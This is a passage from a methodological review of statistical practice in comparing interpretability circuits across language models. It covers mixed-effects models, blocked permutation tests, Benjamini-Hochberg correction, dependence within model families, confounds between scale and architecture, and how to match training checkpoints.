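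A single β_c remains for all models, so the analysis assumes that the condition shifts each model by the same amount. This assumption can hold on one scale but not another. A 10% change in circuit size is about 140 edges in Pythia-160m but about 230 in Pythia-1.4b, so if effects are proportional, researchers should subtract means of logarithms instead of raw counts. If the effect differs in direction between models, changing the scale won't make the shifts equal. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a trade-off in which pooling across model families improves precision but gives an average that may not apply well to any one family.

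The standard error from 75 centred circuits still describes only these five models and says nothing about a sixth.

In prediction studies, the means have to come from the training data alone, or the baseline will contain information from the test data. Yang and Song therefore used only the training prompts to calculate each feature's mean for every combination of model and layer, then subtracted these means from the feature values in both the training and test prompts. They included the layer because sinks tend to form at a characteristic depth, so a predictor could do well just by recognising the layer.

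Subtracting the means was not enough to isolate differences between prompts. For sinks forming within the next four layers, the pooled gain was 0.078, and a gain remained after the subtraction. But ranking prompts only against others from the same model and layer reduced it to about −0.02, with an interval that includes zero. The gain remained for sinks forming within two layers (0.107) and three layers (0.053). Subtracting means equalises a feature's average across models and layers, but a pooled ranking still compares prompts from different models and layers. It can therefore benefit from other differences between them, such as how widely the feature varies, so prompts also have to be scored within each model and layer.

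### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model treats the models in the study as a sample from a larger population. For two conditions, coded as *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, it takes the form

y_id = μ + u_i + (β + v_i)x_id + ε_id.

The random intercept u_i gives each model its own level, and the random slope v_i lets each model's effect differ from the average β. The analysis assumes that both are normally distributed across models. Like fixed effects, it removes differences in level between models, and it includes the variation in their effects in the uncertainty about β.

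The slope determines how much a larger sample of circuits can achieve. With *k* models and *n* draws per cell, the variance of the estimated effect is

σ_v²/k + 2σ²/(kn),

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the effect across models and σ that of the draws within a cell. Suppose σ_v is 10 edges and σ is 6. Five models with three draws per cell give a standard error of 5.0 edges. Raising the number of draws to 300 lowers it only to 4.5, while raising the number of models to 20, still with three draws, lowers it to 2.5. An analysis with random intercepts but no random slopes leaves out the first term, so its standard error keeps shrinking as researchers add draws, even if the effect varies widely between models.

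Five models are too few to estimate σ_v well. Even if a researcher measured each model's effect without error, the 95% confidence interval for σ_v would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Measured effects also contain noise from the draws, which the software has to separate from the true variation between models. If five noisy effects happen to lie close together, the estimate of σ_v can be exactly zero. The analysis then treats the effect as constant across models and overstates its precision.

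Ecologists face the same problem when they study a few sites or populations. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups for a random intercept and warns that with fewer the variance estimate may collapse to zero. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few groups had little influence on the estimated effects of interest or their uncertainty. This is reassuring for simple cases like those simulated, but it doesn't settle the question for circuits, where the effect of a condition may vary between models and its standard error then depends on σ_v. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, describe the choice between fixed and random effects as still debated when there are few groups.

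*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a study of how models process grammatical number, combines results from two models in one regression, with model as a fixed effect and a random intercept for each layer. Treating model as a fixed effect is reasonable because two models are too few to estimate how much models vary in general. But the regression has no interaction between model and condition, so it assumes that the condition has the same effect in both models.

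Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared human answers with those of 42 open-weight models, using random effects for each model. Their test of whether human accuracy on an item predicts model accuracy has 41 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models, although each model answered many items. The result (t = 8.52) is therefore evidence about a population of models in a way that results from five models cannot be.

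### Shuffling labels inside each model

A permutation test doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed. If the condition makes no difference, its labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce an effect as large as the observed one. The shuffling has to stay within blocks, sets of observations that share a model and a draw. Otherwise, shuffling would mix differences between models into the comparison.

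Take the agreement study again. In each draw, three circuits face three test sets, which gives nine accuracies. The numbers below are invented.

| Circuit from | Low test set | Medium test set | High test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 90 | 91 | 94 |
| Medium band | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| High band | 85 | 90 | 97 |

The circuits average 93.3% on their own bands and 90.3% on the others, an advantage of 3.0 points. Of the six ways to assign the three labels to the three circuits, the true one gives the largest advantage; the other five give 0.5, 0.5, −1.0, −1.5 and −1.5. Every assignment pairs each circuit with a different test set, so the advantage cannot come from one circuit being better on all test sets or one test set being easier for all circuits. Controlling for test set difficulty matters here because models tend to find common words easier.

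A single draw cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Makou and colleagues had three draws and shuffled each separately, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 relabellings. The p-value is the share of relabellings whose average advantage is at least as large as the real one. The true labelling is one of the 216, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/216, or 0.0046, which is the value Pythia-410m obtained.

The test assumes that condition labels within a draw would be interchangeable if the condition had no effect. Differences between models and between draws don't affect the result, because the test swaps labels only within the same model and draw. Its conclusion applies only to the model tested.

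For comparison with their copying study, Makou and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test that treats every combination of condition and draw as independent. With all five conditions, two of which were not matched for word length, the advantage was significant in Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b. With only the matched bands, it was not significant in any model (p between 0.21 and 0.42), not even in Pythia-410m. They regard the blocked permutation test as the primary one because circuits from one draw share test data. The small advantages they report for all five models on the copying task come from the Wilcoxon type of test, which is less reliable.

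### Correcting for several models

Testing five models separately gives five chances of a false positive. If the condition has no effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares significant. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one at rank *r* by m/r. If a later result has a lower adjusted value, the earlier one takes that value. The adjusted p-values are called q-values. The relabelling counts in the table follow from the q-values that Makou and colleagues published.

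| Model | Advantage (points) | Relabellings at least as large | p | Multiplier | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 1.9 | 1 of 216 | 0.005 | 5/1 | 0.023 |
| Pythia-70m | 1.8 | 6 of 216 | 0.028 | 5/2 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.1 | 19 of 216 | 0.088 | 5/3 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.8 | 28 of 216 | 0.130 | 5/4 | 0.162 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.2 | 89 of 216 | 0.412 | 5/5 | 0.412 |

Only Pythia-410m remains significant. With two draws instead of three, there would have been only 36 relabellings, so a single model with the smallest possible p-value would have had a q-value of 5/36, or 0.14. The design therefore has to account for the correction from the start.

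The Holm-Bonferroni method is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on, which would give Pythia-70m an adjusted p-value of 0.11 instead of 0.069. Under either method, researchers should decide in advance which tests belong together. Makou and colleagues ran 160 functional tests and 371 structural ones on the copying task, enough to produce about 27 p-values below 0.05 by chance if nothing differed.

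The correction treats each of the five models as a separate question. Testing for any advantage across these models requires a joint test. All five received the same prompts, so an unusual draw of prompts could shift all their results in the same direction. The joint test should therefore apply the same relabelling to every model and compare the average advantage, which again gives 216 possible outcomes.

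### Resampling whole models or draws

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result thousands of times. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups instead of single observations, so all observations from one model stay together. It assumes that the models are independent and numerous enough to represent a population, but makes no assumption about how observations within a model relate to each other.

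An interval computed by resampling reflects variation in whatever was resampled. Yang and Song resampled prompts, so their intervals indicate how much the result might change with new prompts in the same models. Estimating how much it might change with new models requires resampling models.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few groups. Five models allow only 126 distinct resamples, and three draws allow only ten. For the five advantages from the agreement study, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 points, while the t-test gives 0.3 to 2.0. Standard errors that use a formula to adjust for clustering have a similar bias. *GYROval* cites the econometricians Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 groups, and puts the false-positive rate for panels of 11 to 20 models at 8 to 12% when the nominal rate is 5%.

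### Why related models are not independent

Most collections of models include some that are closely related. The Pythia models, for example, share their training text, their tokeniser and much of their architecture. If some peculiarity of that text affects how a network handles rare words, it may do so in all five models. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about Pythia but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

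*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) used a larger and more varied collection of 17 models to test whether the attention heads whose outputs most resemble human brain recordings are also the heads a model needs to complete patterns. It weighted each model equally when averaging the results, so that Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, did not count more than smaller models, and it bootstrapped over models.

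In all 17 models, removing the heads with the highest causal scores did more damage than removing random ones. If the models were independent, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.000015. But eight are Llama models or derived from one, eight are Qwen models, and the last is Phi-4. If each family counted only once, the test would have three observations and the p-value would be 0.25. The strength of the evidence lies between these extremes, depending on how similar models in the same family are. Pinier and colleagues warn that their bootstrap intervals describe variation within this collection, because related models are not independent samples.

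Another of their results shows that model family affects the estimate as well as its uncertainty. The correlation across heads between resemblance to the brain recordings and representation of the abstract pattern averages 0.10 over the 17 models. It is positive in every Llama model, including the derived one, and in every base Qwen model. It is negative in all four instruction-tuned Qwen models (between −0.21 and −0.04) and in Phi-4 (−0.05). The separate figures are more informative than the overall average, which depends on how many tuned Qwen models the collection contains.

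### Non-significance is not equivalence

A non-significant result is poor evidence that nothing changed, as with circuit size in the copying study. In a clearer example from the same study, Makou and colleagues measured how much the edges specific to one band improved accuracy on that band and on the others. With resample ablation, the difference in Pythia-410m was 1.6 percentage points and statistically significant. With mean ablation, the estimated difference rose to 6.8 points but was no longer significant. The estimates also rose in Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, so it would be wrong to conclude from the loss of significance that the advantage had disappeared.

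To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to decide before seeing the data what the smallest difference that matters is, and then show that the true difference is smaller. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a margin of ±0.05 and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to fall inside it. The paper computes the interval by resampling whole scenarios and reports its two models separately. The usual test requires only the 90% interval to fall inside the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

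The average of the five advantages from the agreement study has a 90% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 points. With a margin of two points chosen in advance, this average would be both significantly different from zero and small enough to count as equivalent, because an effect can be real and still too small to matter. The 95% interval reaches just beyond two points, so the stricter rule would not establish equivalence.

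### Significant in one model, not in another

Pythia-410m has an advantage of 1.9 points and Pythia-70m has an advantage of 1.8 points, but only Pythia-410m's is significant after correction. This doesn't show that the models differ, because two almost identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

To claim that an effect differs between two models, researchers have to test the difference itself. For two independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so it is larger than either. If one model has an effect of 20 edges and another has an effect of 8, each with a standard error of 8, the first effect is significant and the second is not. But the difference of 12 edges has a standard error of 11.3, so it could easily be due to chance. In a regression, this is the test of the interaction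 between model and condition.

Makou and colleagues applied the same reasoning to ablation methods and concluded that the agreement results do not establish that the advantage is an artefact of the method. In Pythia-410m, the advantage on the agreement task was 1.9 points with resample ablation, 0.2 with zero ablation and almost nothing with mean ablation. Only the resample advantage was significant, but when they compared it directly with the other two, neither difference was significant after correction. The difference from zero ablation had a p-value of 0.22, and the difference from mean ablation had a p-value of 0.037, which rose to 0.093 after correction.

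## Which differences between models can be mistaken for an effect of scale or architecture?

A statistical test can show that circuits differ between models, but not which property of the models is responsible. Researchers tend to credit the property they used to choose the models, usually the number of parameters or the type of attention. Models that differ in one of these nearly always differ in several other ways, and some of those other differences affect the measured circuit.

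### What changes along with parameter count

Pythia-1b has about two and a half times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only an eighth as many edges (10,009 against 80,581). Its extra parameters come from wider vectors (2,048 dimensions against 1,024), and it has fewer components (144 attention heads and MLP blocks against 408). The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so Pythia-410m has 2.8 times as many components and eight times as many edges. If a researcher plots circuit size in edges against parameter count for the Pythia models, the dip at one billion may come entirely from the shape of the computational graph.

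Attention heads also differ in size and number between models. Each head has 64 dimensions in Pythia-410m and 256 in Pythia-1b (the model's width divided by the number of heads per layer). Removing one head therefore removes 1 of 384 heads in Pythia-410m, but 1 of 128 in Pythia-1b.

A larger model can have more important heads simply because it has more heads in total. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) looked for retrieval heads, which locate the relevant names in an indirect object prompt, in six Pythia models. It found 98 in the 410M model and 389 in the 12B model, but retrieval heads made up about a quarter of all heads in almost every model.

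| Model | Attention heads | Retrieval heads | Share of heads | Share of removed contribution lost at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | −8% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | −28% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | −4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 54% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 68% |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 68% |

Redundancy matters because other components often make up for part of the loss when a researcher ablates a head. In a model that compensates strongly, it takes more ablations to do the same damage, even if the intact model relies on only a few heads. Gupta and colleagues separated the two effects with the identity

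H = D − R − B − N.

*D* is what the ablated heads had contributed directly to the correct name's lead over the wrong one, in logits (the model's raw scores). *H* is how much that lead fell after the ablation. The other terms measure the repair. *R* is the repair from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the correct name's score and do so less after the ablation. *B* is the repair from all other heads and MLP blocks, and *N* is that from the final normalisation.

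Ablating ten heads removes a different number of logits in each model, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations until each removed about 0.8 logits. The correct name's lead then rose slightly in the three smaller models, but in the three larger ones it fell by more than half of the amount removed. Part of the reason is that copy-suppression heads can offset the loss by subtracting less, and they have less to offset it with in the larger models. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

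This contradicts the common expectation that larger models are more redundant, at least for this task. But redundancy does not always decline with size. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that some induction heads in Pythia-160M grew stronger as others weakened, but describes no such compensation in Pythia-14M.

The order of the six models by parameter count matches their order in the last column except for one swap. A match that close, in either direction, would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.017. But the number of attention heads fits the data even better. Pythia-1B has the fewest heads and compensates most, and the jump between 1.4B and 2.8B coincides with a rise from 384 heads to 1,024. Gupta and colleagues' data therefore cannot separate the effect of parameter count from that of head count.

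Each size also has only one training run. If a run developed unusually strong backup heads, that would look like an effect of model size. An accident in one run is unlikely to explain the contrast between the three smaller and three larger models, but it could easily explain why Pythia-1B compensates more than Pythia-410M. The confidence intervals don't capture differences between training runs, since they describe variation over prompts.

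Some measures change with model size even when nothing specific to the circuit does. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured how closely a head's output aligns with the head's value vector for the same token. The cosine similarity falls from 0.483 in GPT-2 to 0.340 in Pythia-6.9B. But the similarity to value vectors from random earlier tokens also falls, and the same-token similarity remains 0.14 to 0.21 higher, with no steady trend across model sizes.

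### Ceilings and floors

Pythia-70m copies correctly on only 30 to 67% of prompts, while the four larger models that Makou and colleagues used are near 100%. This gap distorts any comparison based on accuracy, because the same internal change can affect accuracy very differently when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%.

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the correct token's score exceeds the highest score of any other token, and that this margin is normally distributed over prompts with a standard deviation of 1. An ablation lowers every margin by 1. If the mean margin was 0 before the ablation, accuracy falls from 50% to 16%. If it was 3, accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 97.7%. Dividing by base accuracy doesn't remove the discrepancy, since the first model retains 32% of its accuracy and the second 98%. Comparing the margins would show that the ablation had the same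 effect on both.

Accuracy can also hide real differences when it is at its ceiling. Makou and colleagues found a significant effect of word frequency on base accuracy only in Pythia-70m and concluded that copying is largely independent of frequency in more capable models. This conclusion holds for the models' answers, but the larger models could still favor the correct word by a smaller margin when it is rare.

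*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a ceiling effect that looked like a difference in mechanism. The experiment swapped activations between prompts that differed in harmful content and measured the change in the model's tendency to refuse. The swap shifted refusal in a consistent direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but in both directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was already refusing 83 to 100% of the harmful prompts, so its refusal score had little room to move. The same swap did shift Llama's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the intervention was working.

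### A claim about attention architecture

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than parameter count does. In multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. The query and key vectors determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value vectors carry the information it collects. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

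Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction (predicting B after A when "A B" occurred earlier) and factual recall, such as naming the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until performance fell by 80%. The table gives the number of ablations. The last two columns are for different sets of facts.

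| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is large and appears in all three tasks, but all the models with multi-head attention are Pythia models and all those with grouped-query attention are Qwen2.5 models. Any other difference between the families, including training data, tokeniser and training recipe, could explain the results equally well. Even the prompts for factual recall differed, since Pythia had to complete sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. The six models therefore amount to one comparison between two families, and adding more sizes of either would not separate the effect of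 attention type from that of the other differences.

Besides the sharing of keys and values, the families also differ in how they connect attention to the MLP block. In Pythia, the two work in parallel within a layer, whereas in Qwen2.5 the MLP block receives the heads' output. Ablating attention in the first layer of Qwen2.5 therefore also changes the input to the first MLP block. This could matter because, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the heads whose ablation does the most damage on indirect objects and factual recall are in the first layer.

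Venkatesh concedes that the study cannot fully separate architecture from training, and calls grouped-query attention only "the most parsimonious explanation". Settling the question would require several training runs with grouped-query attention and several without it, all using the same text, tokeniser and recipe. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because sharing keys and values removes parameters, so researchers would have to accept a smaller model or add parameters elsewhere.

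Some of the numbers in the table are also less reliable than they look. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction prompts, so "over 20" is a floor effect and doesn't measure how spread out a circuit is. A model of the same size does well on Makou and colleagues' copying task, where five tokens repeat before the target instead of one, so the prompts may have caused the failure. On factual recall, the 135 ablations in Pythia-160M cover almost all of its 144 heads.

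Venkatesh also reports a sudden transition in factual recall between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper gives the number of ablations the smaller model needs as eight in one place, but as one in the table and elsewhere in the text. The evidence that the circuit moves is better, because ablating the first layer's attention reduces accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model and by more than 90% in the other two models.

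The results for indirect objects depend on a weak baseline. In Venkatesh's tests, the correct name leads by 0.41 logits in Pythia-1.4B and 0.55 in Pythia-6.9B, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured 4.21 and 3.95 in the same models. The prompts differed, but it is unclear whether that explains the gap. An 80% loss in Pythia-1.4B is a drop of 0.33 logits from the first baseline and 3.4 from the second, so the number of heads needed to reach it may be very different.

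### What the shared facts changed

The larger Pythia models know more facts. Pythia-160M got 91 of the 493 facts in the test right, Pythia-1.4B got 265 and Pythia-6.9B got 357. If each model is tested on the facts it knows, the larger models face harder facts on average, so a difference between the models' circuits may come from the facts rather than from scale. Venkatesh therefore repeated the test with the 84 facts that all three models knew.

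This control removed an apparent effect of scale. On each model's own facts, the number of ablations falls from 135 to 36 to 4, as if factual recall became far more concentrated in larger models. On the shared facts, the numbers are 135, 50 and 93, with no steady trend.

Venkatesh concludes that circuits in multi-head models are sensitive to the difficulty of the facts, while those in Qwen2.5 are stable. But the two sets of facts differed much less for Qwen2.5. Its 230 shared facts made up 70% of those its largest model knew, while Pythia's shared facts made up 24% of those Pythia-6.9B knew. The number of ablations also didn't change in Pythia models with high overlap, such as the 160M model (92%). A fair test of stability would change the facts by the same amount in both families.

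The control also works only within a model family. Pythia and Qwen2.5 were still tested on different sets of facts, so it doesn't make the comparison between them fairer.

### One ablation, several heads

An ablation in Qwen2.5 removes more than an ablation in Pythia does, because Venkatesh's method zeroes value vectors, and several query heads share the same ones in grouped-query attention. Venkatesh used TransformerLens, which stores values once per key-value head and copies them to the query heads only when it calculates their outputs, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*. One ablation therefore disrupts six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models.

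In Venkatesh's ranking, the five most important heads for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, which all share one key-value head. The top five in each of the other Qwen2.5 models also share a single key-value head. The five scores in each model are probably repeated measurements of the same ablation.

If we count the outputs of query heads that the ablations disrupt, the comparison changes:

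| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 to 36 | 28 | 7 to 42 |
| Factual recall, shared facts | 50 | 6 | 93 | 7 |

The induction results are ranges because the six ablations could all belong to one group or to six different ones. By this count, Qwen2.5 is no longer more concentrated on indirect objects, the result for induction is uncertain, and the difference in factual recall remains large. The Qwen2.5 figures are upper limits, since disrupting six heads at once does not show that all six mattered. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the output of each query head separately.

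As a control for indirect objects, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network, which did no damage. But the head being tested is in the first layer, and early heads can be important for almost any task because they process the input for everything that follows. Ablating another key-value head from the first layer would be a better control.

### Four tasks in three models of similar size

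Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which use roughly the same number of parameters per token but differ in other ways. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many MLP blocks but uses only a few of them for each token. It has seven billion parameters, of which about one billion are active at a time.

Xu applied one protocol to four tasks: identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparison, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which the prompt states where two people live and then asks about one of them. For each task, Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of heads drawn at random from the same layers, repeating the draw ten times. Every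 word in the prompts was a single token in all three tokenisers.

The table lists the heads that mattered most and the change in accuracy for each, in percentage points. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Name movers attend to the correct name, while S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and suppress it.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
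| Indirect object | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year (−69) | Heads attending to the start year (−1, but a smaller margin) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Sequence | Sequence heads (−38) | Sequence heads (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the correct city, after filtering (−16) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

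All three models prefer the correct name on nearly every indirect object prompt, but a different type of head matters most in each. Ablating previous-token heads nearly eliminates the ability in Pythia but raises accuracy by 26 points in OLMoE. If Xu had compared a small model from one family with a large one from another, this contrast could easily have been mistaken for an effect of scale. The three models have about the same number of active parameters, so scale in that sense cannot explain it.

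Some findings carried over to all three models. The protocol produced interpretable results in each, and Xu's earlier paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), found that each needed three or four induction heads for a synthetic induction task, although Pythia 1B was right on only about 4% of those prompts to begin with. Xu also concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main type of head with a similar effect. The variable-binding results do not fit this conclusion well, since OLMo and OLMoE both rely most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points.

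Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build such abilities on previous-token heads, which were the most important heads in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. The evidence comes from one such model, and on the greater-than task these heads were only slightly more important than the task-specific ones (6.0 points against 4.6). Xu suggests training a mixture-of-experts model on Pythia's data to separate the effect of architecture from that of data. Each of the three models also comes from a single training run.

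Differences in base accuracy limit how well effect sizes can be compared across models. On variable binding, Pythia starts at 49%, OLMo at 79% and OLMoE at 91%. Ablating the heads that Xu first selected in Pythia raised accuracy by 37 points, to 86%, but no ablation could have raised OLMoE's accuracy by more than nine points. On greater-than, all three models start at 99.6%, and ablating the selected heads in OLMo hardly changed the answers but reduced the correct answers' margin by about two logits. Xu therefore recommends reporting margins along with accuracy.

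The random controls also support the doubt about Qwen2.5's first layer. For sequences in OLMo, all the selected heads are in the first layer, and ablating them causes a drop of 81 points. Ablating other heads from that layer causes an average drop of 57.5 points. OLMo has no shared key-value heads, so strong dependence on the first layer does not require grouped-query attention.

### Controls and what they cost

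Comparing models within one family, as Gupta and colleagues did with six Pythia models, removes most differences in data, tokeniser and training recipe. However, the findings then apply only to Pythia until someone repeats them in another family. Gupta and colleagues found a similar overall trend with size in OPT, a family from Meta, when they reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights. Even within a family, the number of layers and heads changes along with size.

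Using the same test items for every model is easy, but it limits the test to items that the weakest model can handle and all tokenisers can represent. Xu's restriction to single tokens left 42 names and 30 cities, and excluded years in the 1900s. The findings may not extend to rare names, long words or difficult facts.

Matching base accuracy as well is harder. Testing each model on the facts it knows gives all models the same accuracy but different facts. Testing them only on facts they all know makes both the same, but leaves only easy facts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead matched models on general ability, comparing models trained to have mostly zero weights with ordinary dense models that predict text about equally well. They then pruned every model to the smallest circuit that reached the same loss on a task.

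The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models, and a difference in overall ability probably doesn't explain this. But Gao and colleagues define an edge as a nonzero weight, so a dense model has more edges between the same number of components by definition. The tasks are also simple choices between two continuations of Python code. Matching models on ability has a more general drawback too, because a less efficient design needs more parameters or training to reach the same level, so the models then differ in those instead.

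Layers need to be matched by relative depth, because layer 12 is halfway through a 24-layer model but at the end of a 12-layer one. Venkatesh reports that the most important head for indirect objects moves deeper as Pythia grows, from layer 8 to 12 to 16. These models have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so the head's relative depth falls from 0.67 to 0.5 and then stays the same.

Comparing two models at the same relative depth can still mislead if one reaches its decision earlier. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly adding harmful content pushes a model towards refusal with how strongly removing it pushes the model away. At layer 16, the asymmetry between these effects differed by 1.03 between Llama and OLMo, which both have 32 layers. Llama's decision was already fixed by then, so removing the content had little effect. At layer 12, before the decision in either model, the difference was 0.26.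 Matching models by stage of processing requires locating the decision in each one first, and the result holds only for the chosen stage.

Researchers can match ablations across models by the number of outputs they affect, the share of the network they cover or the damage they do. In a layer with 16 query heads, replacing what one key-value head supplies changes four outputs if there are four key-value heads, and all 16 if there is only one (*Periodic Weak Spots*, 2026). *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) matches by share, comparing the top 2% of heads in each of 12 models. Gupta and colleagues matched the damage, sometimes by weakening a head's output without removing it. Matching damage makes the models' responses comparable, but it can't measure how many heads each model needs for the task.

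Training pairs of models that differ in one factor gives the clearest evidence. Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of a small model from each of eight starting points, using the same text in the same order. One version was unchanged, one could learn to remove the part of each head's output aligned with its own value vector, and one could learn to remove the part aligned with an arbitrary direction. The option to remove the value-aligned part lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats (p = 0.0023), while the arbitrary-direction option had no detectable effect. The full set of runs cost $15.58, but the models have only 50.9 million parameters and were trained on about 400 million tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for Pythia. Basavaraj and Kumar warn that the effect could differ at larger scales, and could even reverse.

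Researchers can study grouped-query attention with less compute by converting a trained multi-head model instead of training a new one. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) reports that average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 71.4% to 65.0% after a simple conversion to eight key-value heads, and to 68.4% when the heads were aligned first. Researchers would therefore have to match accuracy again before comparing circuits. A converted model also keeps circuits that formed under multi-head attention, so it can show how sharing keys and values changes an existing circuit, but not which circuits develop when a model is trained with grouped-query attention from the start.

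## How should checkpoints and training runs be matched?

Models change throughout training, so even when two models differ in only one factor, a researcher has to decide which checkpoints to compare. The usual options are to match checkpoints by training steps, tokens processed, loss (the average error in predicting the next token) or accuracy on the task.

### One comparison, four answers

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether model B uses more attention heads for a task than model A. A processes 1 million tokens per training step and B processes 2 million. At step 4,000, A has processed 4 billion tokens, has a loss of 3.0 and solves 80% of the prompts with a circuit of six heads. The table shows which checkpoint of B each matching rule selects.

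| Matched on | Step | Tokens | Loss | Accuracy | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,000 | 4 billion | 3.1 | 60% | 10 |
| Loss | 3,000 | 6 billion | 3.0 | 70% | 8 |
| Accuracy | 3,500 | 7 billion | 2.95 | 80% | 6 |
| Steps | 4,000 | 8 billion | 2.9 | 95% | 4 |

B has the larger circuit if the researcher matches tokens or loss, and the smaller one if the researcher matches steps. At equal accuracy, the circuits are the same size.

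Steps and tokens give different answers whenever batch sizes differ. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size and context length of small language models and recorded when induction heads appeared. Their results fit the formula

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where *U* is the number of steps, *B* the number of sequences per step, *C* the number of tokens per sequence and *T* a constant of about 574,000. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the formula predicts induction heads after about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and about 1,300 steps for a batch of 128. In tokens the order reverses, with 46 million for the smaller batch and 170 million for the larger. At step 2,000, only the large-batch model would have induction heads. At 100 million tokens, only the small-batch model would.

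All Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so matching checkpoints by step also matches them by tokens seen. In other families, a suitable checkpoint may not exist. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

One reason to match checkpoints by loss is that a model's abilities may depend on how well it predicts text in general. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models of different sizes gain many abilities once their loss falls below a common threshold. In its own experiments on artificial time series, the loss of larger models fell earlier in training, so matching on loss would pair an early checkpoint of a large model with a later one of a small model. Losses are comparable only if the models predict the same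 text with the same tokeniser and the same amount of context. Aoyama and colleagues split their validation text into chunks of 64 tokens so that models with longer contexts could not use more preceding text to make their predictions.

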